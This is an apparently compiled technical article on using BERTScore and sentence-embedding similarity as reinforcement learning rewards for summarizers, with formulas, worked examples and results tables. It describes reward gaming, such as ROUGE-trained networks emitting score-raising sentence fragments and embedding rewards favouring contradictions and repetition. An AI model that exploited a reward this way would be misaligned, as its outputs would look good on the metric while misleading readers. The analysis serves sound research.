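# BERTScore and sentence-embedding similarity as reinforcement learning rewards for text generation

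## Why were text generators rewarded for matching a reference, and why was ROUGE replaced?

BERTScore and sentence-embedding similarity are automatic measures of how close two texts are in meaning. Both rely on embeddings, vectors that a neural network assigns to words or sentences so that texts used in similar ways get similar vectors. Researchers built such measures to grade machine-generated summaries and translations against a text written by a person. From 2019 on, they also used them as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs with a formula and making high-scoring outputs more probable. Rewards based on embeddings, called similarity rewards here, were meant to improve on rewards that count shared words, especially the ROUGE family of scores.

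Much of the early work was on summarization. An extractive summarizer copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive one writes its own. Researchers train abstractive summarizers on pairs of a source text and a human-written summary, called the reference. The usual collection pairs news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with their published highlights. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used a version with 287,113 training pairs, in which articles averaged 632 tokens (roughly, words) and summaries averaged 53. *Deep Learning Models for Automatic Summarization* (Lemberger, 2020) points out that no document has one objectively best summary, and that readers would judge many different ones equally good. The collection still provides only one reference per article, and the methods described below depend on comparing generated summaries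 with it.

### Two complaints about next-word training

The ordinary way to learn from such pairs is next-word prediction, also called teacher forcing. The network reads the article x and the reference up to some point, gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training raises the probability of the word that the reference actually has there. As a loss, a number that training makes smaller, this is

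L(next-word) = −Σₜ log p(y\*ₜ | y\*₁ … y\*ₜ₋₁, x)

where y\* is the reference and the sum runs over its words.

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) objected that the network always continues a correct text during training. In use, it continues whatever it has written so far, including mistakes, so one bad word can lead to another. They named this mismatch exposure bias. One possible fix is to feed the network some of its own words during training while keeping the reference as the target, but the targets then no longer fit what came before. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has already written "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again. Scoring the finished text avoids this problem because it doesn't require a correct word at each position.

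The harm from exposure bias is less settled than the early papers assumed. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reported a limited loss of quality that did not grow as the text got longer, and concluded that the field may have overestimated the problem. The concern has returned with models that write long chains of reasoning. In *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), a small model trained on a larger model's text accumulated errors quickly when it continued its own. The remedy there is on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes and a stronger teacher supplies a target for each next token, so rewards are no longer the only way to train a model on its own output. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) places this method in the same line of research as the work of Ranzato and colleagues.

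The other objection was that researchers trained networks on word probabilities but ranked them by ROUGE or by BLEU, its counterpart in translation. They could not simply put ROUGE into the loss, because training adjusts each weight in the network according to how a slight change in that weight would change the loss. The ROUGE score of a given string of words does not depend on the weights, so its derivative is zero and gives the optimizer no information about how to adjust them.

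Reinforcement learning offered a way around both objections, but it required a score for any text the network might produce. People could not supply enough scores. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, estimated that even a simple manual evaluation at one annual summarization contest would take more than 3,000 hours. A training method that scores two outputs per article needs 574,226 scores for a single pass over the CNN/Daily Mail pairs. The references already existed, and comparing an output's words with theirs takes very little computation.

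### What ROUGE-L counts

ROUGE-L, the ROUGE variant most often used to reward summarizers, is based on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of this subsequence divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the output. ROUGE-L is usually their harmonic mean. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The output "police kill the gunman" shares three words in order and scores 0.75. "The gunman kill police" reverses who killed whom, and it scores 0.5 because it shares two words in order.

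Synonyms are another matter. Clark, Celikyilmaz and Smith (2019), in *Sentence Mover's Similarity*, came across a news summary with "sought medical attention" where the reference had "asked for medical help". Cut down to one short pair, the arithmetic goes like this:

- Reference: "Gray asked for medical help" (five words).
- Output: "Gray sought medical attention" (four words).
- Longest common subsequence: "Gray medical" (two words), so recall is 2/5, precision is 2/4, and ROUGE-L is 0.44.

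The false sentence "Gray asked for legal help" shares four of five words with the same reference and scores 0.80. Training on this reward pushes a network to copy the reference's vocabulary but barely pushes it to get the one decisive word right. Clark and colleagues also found that rearranging the clauses of a human summary without changing its meaning cut its ROUGE-L score by 20 percent, while repeating phrases back to back in the original summary cut it by only 11 percent.

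### From a score to a gradient

The way around the missing derivative is to stop asking about one output and ask about the average over all of them. Write p(y) for the probability that the network gives to an output y, and r(y) for the reward of that output. The expected reward is

J = Σ p(y) r(y)

over all possible outputs. The rewards are fixed numbers, but the probabilities depend on the weights, so J has a derivative even though r has none:

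∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y)

Nobody can add up every possible text. But ∇p(y) equals p(y) ∇log p(y), by the ordinary rule for the derivative of a logarithm, and substituting it gives

∇J = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y)

This is an average over texts drawn from the network, so it can be estimated from a sample. The network generates one output yˢ by drawing each word at random from its own probabilities, the formula gives it a score r(yˢ), and the update follows r(yˢ) ∇log p(yˢ). This policy gradient algorithm is called REINFORCE.

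On its own, the method is very noisy. ROUGE-L is never negative, so training raises the probability of every sample, good or bad, and learning depends on raising good samples slightly more. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward can make single updates much less erratic. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) proves that this does not change the average update, provided b does not depend on the sampled words. The baseline adds b Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) to the gradient, which is b times the derivative of Σ p(y), and that derivative is zero because probabilities always sum to 1.

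Ranzato and colleagues had trained a small extra predictor to estimate the baseline. Rennie and colleagues dropped it and used the reward of the network's own greedy output ŷ, the text that results from taking the most probable word at every step. This is self-critical training, and its loss is

L(RL) = −(r(yˢ) − r(ŷ)) log p(yˢ)

The term in brackets is the advantage. Suppose the sampled summary scores 0.67 and the greedy one 0.65. The advantage is 0.02, and minimizing the loss makes the sampled summary slightly more probable. Suppose also that, at one position in the summary, the network gave three possible words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first was sampled. The gradient of the loss for each word's raw score is the advantage times the word's probability, minus the advantage if the word was the one sampled. A gradient descent step of size 1 therefore changes the three raw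 scores by +0.016, −0.010 and −0.006, which raises the sampled word's probability from 0.200 to 0.204. If the sampled summary had scored 0.60, the advantage would have been −0.05 and the word would have become less likely. Every word in the summary gets the same advantage, including any that made the summary worse, so it takes many samples to distinguish the useful words from the rest.

Training on these rewards doesn't work from scratch. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, a randomly initialized network almost never produces text worth reinforcing, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time. They first trained the network to predict the next word, then gradually moved to training on the reward. Later systems kept that order, but most switched to the reward all at once after next-word training.

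A descendant of self-critical training now serves large language models. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has no greedy output. The model writes a whole group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that report), and the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

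If four summaries have rewards of 0.67, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.68, their mean is 0.65 and their standard deviation is about 0.031, so their advantages are 0.65, 0, −1.62 and 0.97. The first summary beats its baseline by the same 0.02 as before, but dividing by the standard deviation makes that gap more than thirty times larger. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes this step because it weights prompts unequally, depending on how spread out their rewards are. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that without the division, GRPO's advantage is, up to a constant factor, the reward minus the average reward of the other samples. That differs from the self-critical advantage only in its baseline. The division could matter a good deal for a similarity reward, because if all the candidates score within a few hundredths of each other, it inflates the differences whether they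 reflect meaning or noise.

*Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (Liang, 2025) compares self-critical training with GRPO on image captions, using the word-overlap metric CIDEr as the reward. Next-word training reached 84.3, self-critical training 97.6 and GRPO 100.0. On a smaller dataset, self-critical training sometimes collapsed, which Liang attributes partly to its reliance on a single, possibly poor greedy output as the baseline. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline, because GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalizes drift from the starting model.

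### High scores and broken sentences

This training method could therefore raise almost any score, but Ranzato and colleagues had already found a hint that raising one could lower another. On headline writing, training on ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, raised that score from 13.01 to 16.22. The same network scored 5.80 on BLEU, which counts words in a different way, while a network trained only to predict the next word scored 8.16.

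Paulus and colleagues trained three versions of a recurrent network: one to predict the next word, one to maximize ROUGE-L through self-critical training, and one on a mixture of the two losses. Five people then graded each version's summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which version had written each summary.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
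| Next-word only | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed loss | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The network with the best ROUGE-L score wrote the summaries that readers liked least, by a wide margin. Its summaries typically ended in sentence fragments. One summary of a Formula 1 report includes "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words, while the far more readable one from the network trained to predict the next word scored 41.58. Each fragment adds a few more words that the reference might contain, and ROUGE-L doesn't require sentences to end properly. A ROUGE-2 reward was no better, because the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

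Their repair was the mixed loss,

L(mixed) = γ L(RL) + (1 − γ) L(next-word)

with γ = 0.9984. The next-word term works as a language model, since it keeps the network close to sentences that a person might write. A share of 0.0016 looks too small to matter, but the two losses differ in scale, as Li, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, note of the same setting. With an advantage of 0.02, the sampled summary's log-probability carries a weight of about 0.02 and the reference's a weight of 0.0016, a ratio of roughly 12 to 1 and not the 624 to 1 that γ suggests.

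The mixture kept less than half of the ROUGE-L gain, but it scored higher than plain next-word training on both human ratings, though only by about 0.3 points. Self-critical training therefore helped once another term kept it from optimizing ROUGE-L alone. The resulting summaries were not always accurate. The mixed-loss summary of the Formula 1 story reads smoothly but calls Jenson Button a "team mate" in races where the article is discussing Hamilton and Rosberg.

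### The case for rewarding meaning

If the ROUGE reward was at fault, a better reward might make the added next-word loss unnecessary. Li and colleagues, who trained the first summarizer on BERTScore, argued that rewarding exact word matches inevitably makes summaries repetitive and incoherent. "Inevitably" is too strong, since a small amount of next-word loss helped Paulus and colleagues avoid this, but exact matching does fail to credit synonyms. BERTScore compares words by their embeddings, so "sought" can earn credit against "asked for". Sentence-embedding similarity goes further and compares one vector for the whole output with one for the whole reference. Researchers hoped that either reward would credit a summarizer for conveying the right meaning in any words, and would stop crediting it for stray matching fragments.

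Some evidence supported the hope. Clark and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgments of machine-written news summaries. ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of 0.117 with the human judgments, which is close to no relation. Their best measure, built on sentence embeddings, reached 0.258. That is a clear improvement but still a weak guide for an optimizer, which reinforces whatever scores well. The summary with "sought medical attention" was among those that the embedding measures rated highest and ROUGE-L rated lowest. In that summary, six police officers were suspended with pay, but in the reference they were suspended without pay.

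## How do BERTScore and sentence-embedding similarity turn two texts into a reward?

Policy gradient training needs only a number r(y) for each output y, so an embedding score can replace ROUGE-L without any other change to the algorithm.

### BERTScore, step by step

BERT is a neural network that learned to represent language by guessing hidden words in large amounts of text. Its tokenizer splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of rarer words, and the network computes a vector for each token from the whole sentence. The word "bank" therefore gets a different vector in a sentence about interest rates than in one about a river. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses these vectors, called contextual embeddings, to compare an output with a reference.

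BERT computes new vectors at each layer, so someone has to choose which layer to use. Zhang and colleagues found that intermediate layers gave scores closest to human ratings of translations. For English, they recommend RoBERTa-large, a later variant of BERT, and use the vectors from layer 17 of 24.

The next step is a table of cosine similarities. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A reference of k tokens and an output of m tokens give k × m similarities. Each reference token takes its highest similarity with any output token, and the average of these values is recall. Each output token takes its highest similarity with any reference token, and the average of those values is precision:

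R = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(y\*ᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(y\*ᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here y\*ᵢ and yⱼ are the vectors of single tokens. Zhang and colleagues call this greedy matching because each token is paired with its best match, even if that match is already paired with another token. They recommend F1 as the most reliable of the three numbers. Recall alone would be a risky reward because it uses each reference token's best match in the output, so adding words to the output could not lower it if the other vectors stayed the same.

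BERTScore can optionally give rare words more weight. The weight of a token is −log of the fraction of references that contain it, so a word found in every reference weighs 0 and a word found in one reference out of 100 weighs 4.6. Recall then becomes a weighted average. In the translation tests, this helped only sometimes, and only a little.

Two rewards that are both called "BERTScore" may be quite different scores, because the software can use different networks. The page for the official software, PyPI's *BERTScore*, lists support for about 130 networks and recommends a newer one, DeBERTa-xlarge-MNLI, over the default RoBERTa-large. It also says that BERT and RoBERTa accept only 510 tokens and that the software cuts off the rest. Text after that point in a long output therefore cannot affect the reward.

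Unlike ROUGE, BERTScore changes smoothly with its input vectors, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it could serve directly as a training loss. But a sampled output is a string of separate words, and derivatives can't pass through the step that picks each word. Training on the score directly requires replacing each picked word with a blend of word vectors, weighted by the generator's probabilities. Otherwise, training still needs the policy gradient, as it did with ROUGE.

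### The original evidence

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore mainly on translations and image captions, which are usually one sentence long. For the 2018 round of WMT, an annual translation contest, people had rated the output of 149 systems. On German-to-English sentences, BERTScore's F1 had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.550 with the human ratings, compared with 0.415 for BLEU. Ignoring ties, this means that BERTScore ranked two translations in the same order as the raters about 78 percent of the time, compared with about 71 percent for BLEU. On Chinese-to-English sentences, the figures were 63 percent for BERTScore and 59 percent for BLEU.

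The choice between precision, recall and F1 made a large difference in some tests. Across twelve captioning systems, recall had a correlation of 0.888 with the share of captions that people found at least as good as a human's, compared with 0.322 for F1, −0.105 for precision and 0.090 for ROUGE-L. For five Turkish-to-English translation systems, the correlation was 0.791 for precision and 0.054 for recall. With so few systems, one or two can change the result considerably, but these tests give little reason to expect one variant to suit every task.

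The test closest to summarization used sentences and short paragraphs that people or programs had shortened. F1 had a correlation of 0.58 with ratings of how well the shortened text kept the meaning, compared with 0.51 for ROUGE-L. The gain was smaller than in translation.

Zhang and colleagues also tested pairs of sentences that differ by swapped words, such as flights "from New York to Florida" and "from Florida to New York". A useful score should be higher for real paraphrases than for these near-copies. BERTScore ranked a randomly chosen paraphrase above a randomly chosen false one 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.7 percent for BLEU, which is barely above chance, and 83.1 percent for a classifier trained on such pairs. Zhang and colleagues present this as robustness, which is fair in comparison with BLEU, but BERTScore used as a reward would still score the false paraphrase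 higher in almost a third of such comparisons.

The BERTScore paper's examples of disagreement with human raters are more worrying for anyone who wants to train on the score. The raters and BERTScore each ranked 560 German-to-English translations from most to least similar to their references. One translation changed "German" to "English" in a sentence about people who lack knowledge of German. The raters ranked it 558th, but BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another translation said "the men predominate among the staff" where the reference said that most of the staff are men. The raters ranked it 77th, but BERTScore ranked it 525th.

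### How a contradiction can beat a paraphrase

The toy example below uses invented similarities to show how such a ranking comes about. The reference is "the bank raised rates". Each column shows one reference token's best match in the output.

| Output | the | bank | raised | rates | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the bank cut rates" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.9475 |
| "the lender increased borrowing costs" | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.8950 |

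The false sentence scores higher than the paraphrase, although the paraphrase has the better match for "raised", the word that decides whether the sentence is true. The paraphrase loses more on "bank" and "rates" than it gains on "raised". Switching to precision would not lower the false sentence's score below 0.9475, because each of its words can be matched in the other direction with the same similarity.

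With the other numbers unchanged, the similarity between "raised" and "cut" would have to fall below 0.64 for the paraphrase to score higher. Giving rare words more weight doesn't easily fix this. If "the" weighs 0, "bank" and "rates" weigh 3 each and "raised" weighs 4, recall is 0.928 for the sentence with "cut" and 0.882 for the paraphrase. The weight of "raised" would have to be almost 10 to reverse the order. In longer texts, the wrong verb affects the score even less because it is one token among many. In a reference of 53 tokens, the average length in the CNN/Daily Mail collection, a drop from 0.98 to 0.85 on one token lowers recall by about 0.0025.

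Nothing in the formula prevents this, because it averages how close tokens are and has no term for whether two sentences can both be true. A contradiction could affect the score only through the token vectors. These carry some information about the rest of the sentence, so replacing "raised" with "cut" also moves the vectors for "bank" and "rates" a little, which is why the table has 0.98 in those columns and not 1.

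Opposites also tend to have similar vectors. Networks learn what a word means from the words around it, and "raised" and "cut" both appear between "banks" and "rates". *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) described this problem for older embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Contextual networks have only partly overcome it. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026), simple classifiers trained on the internal vectors of three language models could tell antonyms from synonyms, almost perfectly for Llama. Cosine similarity between the vectors did not separate the two. The experiment measured cosine similarity for words without a surrounding sentence, so it doesn't show exactly what happens inside BERTScore. But it suggests that the vectors often contain the information and that cosine similarity,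 which combines all their dimensions, fails to use it.

### Greedy and one-to-one matching

Greedy matching can also fail to penalize repetition. Suppose the reference is "the bank raised rates", the output is "the bank raised rates raised rates", and every output word has a similarity of 0.98 with its counterpart in the reference. Both copies of "raised" and "rates" match the same reference words, so precision, recall and F1 are all still 0.98. ROUGE-L, which uses each reference word at most once, gives the same output a precision of 4/6 and an F1 of 0.80. BLEU also limits how often a word can count. In *Rewarding Semantic Similarity under Optimized Alignments for AMR-to-Text Generation*, Jin and Gildea describe the result of greedy matching as excess credit.

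They avoid it with one-to-one matching. An algorithm pairs output tokens with reference tokens to minimize the total distance, using each token at most once. Unpaired tokens contribute zero. In the example, four of the six output tokens are paired, so precision falls to 4 × 0.98 / 6 = 0.65 and F1 to 0.78.

Soft matching lies between these two methods and lets a token divide its weight among several partners. *MoverScore* (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019) treats the tokens of one text as piles of earth and those of the other as holes. The score depends on the least work needed to move all the earth into the holes, where work is the amount moved times the distance between the vectors. Because each hole has a fixed size, two copies of a word can't both fill the same one. Zhao and colleagues show that BERTScore is a special case of this total work, without the search for the plan that minimizes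 it. They call BERTScore's matching one-to-one, by which they mean that each token picks a single partner, though several tokens may pick the same one.

The more careful matching hardly mattered for grading finished translations. Zhang and colleagues applied greedy matching and transport to the same BERT vectors and compared the scores with human ratings for seven language pairs. In the plainest setup, greedy matching had a correlation of 0.680 for German and 0.727 for Turkish, while transport over single words had 0.655 and 0.715. With all of MoverScore's refinements added to both, transport was slightly ahead for Turkish and greedy matching for German. Jin and Gildea nevertheless got better results from one-to-one matching when they trained a generator on it. These findings are compatible because translation systems in a contest presumably don't repeat themselves much, so a loophole for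 repetition rarely changes their ranking, whereas training makes a generator more likely to produce any repetition that raises the reward.

One-to-one matching still doesn't penalize contradictions. In "the bank cut rates", each token already matches a different token in the other text, so the score stays at 0.9475.

### Comparing whole sentences

Sentence-embedding similarity compares one vector per text instead of matching tokens. A bi-encoder runs each text through a network separately to produce its vector, and the similarity is the cosine between the two vectors. In the standard design, which Reimers and Gurevych (2019) introduced in *Sentence-BERT*, a text's vector is the average of its token vectors.

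Averaging BERT's token vectors works badly if BERT hasn't been trained to produce sentence embeddings. On seven sets of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, the cosine between these averages had a mean rank correlation of 0.55 with the ratings, compared with 0.61 for averages of older, fixed word vectors. Reimers and Gurevych raised the correlation to 0.75 by training BERT further on about a million sentence pairs labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. A small classifier learns to predict the label from the two sentence vectors and the difference between them. Scoring uses only the cosine between the two vectors, without the classifier. The training pushes the vectors of contradictory sentences to differ in a way the classifier can detect, but it doesn't require their cosine to be low.

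A cross-encoder joins the two texts with a separator and runs them through the network together, so each word's representation can depend on words in the other text. A final layer turns the result into a predicted similarity. On a standard set of rated sentence pairs, the best cross-encoder that Reimers and Gurevych tested had a rank correlation of 0.888 with human ratings, against 0.861 for the bi-encoder with the same training. The gap was wider when they trained on arguments about two controversial topics and tested on a third, at 0.603 against 0.531. They attribute this to the cross-encoder's ability to compare the two sentences word by word, while a bi-encoder has to fit everything that might matter about a sentence into one vector before any comparison.

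Slowness, the usual objection to cross-encoders, matters less for rewards because a reward compares each output only with its own reference. Reimers and Gurevych calculated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 65 hours with a cross-encoder and 5 seconds with a bi-encoder, because the cross-encoder has to read all 50 million possible pairs. *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (2022) notes that a cross-encoder has no separate vectors to compute in advance. At the cross-encoder speed in that estimate, the 574,226 scores for one pass over the CNN/Daily Mail training pairs would take about 45 minutes, and somewhat longer in practice because summaries are longer than single sentences. BERTScore would take 50 minutes at the 192.5 pairs per second that Zhang and colleagues measured on an older graphics card.

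*Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021) compared bi-encoders, cross-encoders and BERTScore for grading an answer against a reference answer, and proposed the cross-encoder as a new measure. Because a cross-encoder processes both texts together, it could in principle learn to give contradictions a score near zero. Whether it does depends on the ratings in its training data.

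The common scale runs from 0, for no overlap in meaning, to 5, for equivalence. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a rating of 2 with the sentences "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together". A network that learned this scale perfectly would give that pair 0.4 after division by 5. It would penalize the contradiction but still give credit for the birds and the nest. The sentences in that year's English test set averaged 8.7 words, so a summary of several sentences is well outside what the ratings cover.

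Ratings of relatedness are a poorer basis because, as Cer and colleagues point out, "night" and "day" are closely related without being similar. In *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, by Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014), people rated the relatedness of sentence pairs from 1 to 5 and separately marked contradictions. Of the 712 contradictory pairs in the training half, 653 had a relatedness above about 3, and 155 of those were in the top band, from 4 to 5. One pair, rated 3.6, consists of a sentence about boys playing outdoors near a smiling man and a sentence that denies both the boys and the smile. A cross-encoder that reproduced these ratings faithfully would give contradictions high rewards.

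### Sentence mover's similarity

For texts of several sentences, a single vector is a crude summary. The measure with which Clark and colleagues beat ROUGE-L, sentence mover's similarity, keeps one vector per sentence and applies the earth-moving idea to sentences. Each sentence weighs as much as its share of the words in its text. If Tᵢⱼ is the weight that moves from output sentence i to reference sentence j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between their vectors, the similarity is

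SMS = exp(−min Σ Tᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ)

where the minimum runs over all plans that move the whole weight of the output onto the whole weight of the reference.

If an output has sentences of 12 and 8 words and a reference has two sentences of 10 words each, the sentence weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for the output and 0.5 and 0.5 for the reference. Suppose the first output sentence is at distance 1 from the first reference sentence and 3 from the second, while the second output sentence is at distances 4 and 2. The plan with the smallest total weighted distance moves 0.5 from first to first, the remaining 0.1 from first to second, and 0.4 from second to second. The total is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.6, and the similarity is exp(−1.6), or 0.20. Because all the weight must be moved, an extra sentence on another subject raises the total.

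Sentence order doesn't affect this calculation, which can be an advantage. In Clark and colleagues' test, rearranging clauses lowered ROUGE-L but left this score unchanged, while repeating phrases cut this score by 11 percent.

But their sentence vectors are averages of word vectors, so word order can be lost too. With fixed word vectors, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same average and get the same score, whereas ROUGE-L scores them differently. In their comparison with human ratings, Clark and colleagues also removed punctuation and stopwords, very common words that supposedly carry little meaning. Many stopword lists include both "with" and "without". With such a list and fixed word vectors, officers "suspended with pay" and officers "suspended without pay" get the same sentence vector.

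### What rescaling changes, and what it doesn't

Raw BERTScores are hard to interpret because they fall in a narrow range. With RoBERTa-large, they often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, according to the software's note *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that the vectors in BERT and similar networks point into a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. In the middle layers of GPT-2, an early language model, even random words had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6.

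Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version. They compute BERTScore for a large number of random sentence pairs, take the average b as the practical zero point, and stretch the rest:

r̂ = (r − b) / (1 − b)

On the 2018 German-to-English data, rescaling lowers the average score from 0.9311 to 0.5758. Precision, recall and F1 each have their own b. Because the rescaling is linear, it doesn't change any ranking or correlation with human ratings. Zhang and colleagues say its only purpose is to make the scores more readable.

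With b = 0.85, the recall of the contradiction, "the bank cut rates", falls from 0.9475 to 0.65, and that of the paraphrase falls from 0.895 to 0.30. The contradiction still scores higher, and the gap grows from 0.0525 to 0.35.

In self-critical training, the larger gap has a direct effect, because the advantage becomes

r̂(yˢ) − r̂(ŷ) = (r(yˢ) − r(ŷ)) / (1 − b)

Because b cancels only in the numerator, every gradient from the reward is multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.67. If the network samples the contradiction while its greedy output is the paraphrase, a plain gradient step now reinforces the contradiction 6.67 times as strongly.

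A larger learning rate would have the same effect, so the factor is fairly harmless when the reward is the only term in the loss. Adam, which both Clark and colleagues and Jin and Gildea used, removes most of the effect because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. In a mixed loss, however, the factor shifts the balance toward the reward and away from next-word prediction, which keeps the sentences fluent. Jin and Gildea gave the reward a weight of 0.3 and next-word prediction a weight of 0.7. If someone rescaled the reward with b = 0.85 and kept those weights, the balance would be the same as with weights of 0.74 on the raw reward and 0.26 on next-word prediction.

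GRPO cancels the change completely. Rescaling subtracts b from every reward in the group and from their mean, so b drops out of the difference. It also divides both that difference and the standard deviation by 1 − b, so this drops out of the ratio:

Âᵢ = [(rᵢ − mean) / (1 − b)] / [standard deviation / (1 − b)] = Aᵢ

In a group of just the two toy outputs, the contradiction gets an advantage of +1 and the paraphrase gets −1, both before and after rescaling. If a trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, rescaling multiplies the advantages by 6.67.

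The cancellation also requires the similarity score to be the whole reward. If a trainer adds a length penalty or a fact check, rescaling changes the weight of the similarity score relative to the added term. The cancellation works only for linear transformations, and the exponential in sentence mover's similarity is nonlinear. Replacing exp(−cost) with −cost keeps the order of the candidates but changes the relative gaps between them, which changes the advantages that GRPO computes.

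## Did BERTScore rewards produce better summaries than ROUGE rewards?

In the most direct human comparison of the two rewards, by Li and colleagues (2019), people preferred the summaries from networks trained on BERTScore. But the network trained on ROUGE repeated itself badly, which an ordinary precaution would have prevented, and nobody asked the judges whether the summaries were true.

### One network, six training objectives

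The summarizer was a small pointer-generator network, which at each step can either choose a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the article. Copying lets it use names it has never seen before. Li and colleagues trained it on two datasets, Gigaword and CNN/Daily Mail. Gigaword has 3.8 million training pairs, each matching a short news passage with a one-sentence summary. CNN/Daily Mail calls for summaries of several sentences. For this dataset, they kept the first 400 tokens of each article and limited summaries to 100 tokens.

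All six versions began with next-word training. One had no further training, and the other five continued with self-critical training on ROUGE-L, BERTScore's F1, or a mixture. In the mixtures with next-word loss, the reward had a weight of 0.998 on Gigaword and 0.9984 on CNN/Daily Mail, the value Paulus and colleagues used. The mixture of the two rewards weighted them equally. The BERTScore reward gave rare words no extra weight.

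| Training | Gigaword BERTScore | Gigaword ROUGE-L | CNN/Daily Mail BERTScore | CNN/Daily Mail ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word only | 65.78 | 40.77 | 62.77 | 29.46 |
| ROUGE-L | 61.46 | 42.73 | 60.11 | 33.89 |
| ROUGE-L + next-word | 66.50 | 42.72 | 61.38 | 33.07 |
| BERTScore + ROUGE-L | 66.48 | 42.95 | 65.01 | 33.61 |
| BERTScore + next-word | 67.02 | 42.29 | 66.64 | 31.28 |
| BERTScore | 67.06 | 41.73 | 66.93 | 30.96 |

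Training on BERTScore gave the highest BERTScores, as expected, so the scores that a network did not train on are more informative. Without next-word loss, the BERTScore reward still raised ROUGE-L above the level of next-word training, by 1.0 point on Gigaword and 1.5 points on CNN/Daily Mail. The ROUGE-L reward, also without next-word loss, lowered BERTScore by 4.3 and 2.7 points.

The equal mixture of rewards looks like the best compromise. On CNN/Daily Mail, it scored only 0.28 points lower on ROUGE-L than the pure ROUGE-L reward, and 4.9 points higher on BERTScore. But Li and colleagues did not include it in their human evaluation.

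They also argue that BERTScore, unlike ROUGE, doesn't need next-word loss to produce readable text, and therefore introduces no exposure bias. The scores fit the first claim, since adding next-word loss to the BERTScore reward changed them very little. The second claim is too strong, because even the run that used only the BERTScore reward started from a network trained to predict the next word.

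### Repetition and new wording

For four of the six versions, Li and colleagues measured how much of the output repeated itself and how much of it did not appear in the article. They counted single words on Gigaword and five-word sequences (5-grams) on CNN/Daily Mail.

| Training | Gigaword: repeated words | Gigaword: words not in article | CNN/Daily Mail: repeated 5-grams | CNN/Daily Mail: 5-grams not in article |
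|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L + next-word | 11.57% | 16.33% | 66.82% | 21.32% |
| BERTScore + ROUGE-L | 18.42% | 15.97% | 50.41% | 34.70% |
| BERTScore + next-word | 20.15% | 16.24% | 25.98% | 31.80% |
| BERTScore | 7.20% | 19.17% | 22.03% | 41.35% |

Two thirds of the 5-grams in the ROUGE-trained network's news summaries were repeats. With BERTScore training, the share was 22 percent, which is still high. The figures leave out the network that had only next-word training, so it is unclear whether the ROUGE-L reward caused the repetition or just failed to remove it.

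Greedy matching can fail to penalize repetition, so the drop needs an explanation. One likely reason is that a repeated word changes the contextual vectors around it. Another is the 100-token limit, because a summary that repeats itself has less room to cover the rest of the reference, which lowers its recall.

We can check the first reason against a printed example. The reference summary is "european finance ministers urge swedes to vote yes to euro", and the article reports that the ministers urged a "yes" to adopting the euro.

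| Ending of the output | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "vote yes to euro" | 96.63 | 93.47 |
| "vote yes to euro euro" | 95.05 | 93.47 |
| "vote yes to adopting euro" | 90.38 | 88.89 |

The pure BERTScore network produced the version with "euro euro". The repetition lowered the BERTScore by 1.58 points, so the metric does penalize repetition here. But "adopting", a word taken from the article, lowered it by 6.25 points. If the network's greedy output had been the sentence with "adopting" and its sampled output the one with "euro euro", self-critical training would have reinforced the repetition with an advantage of 0.047.

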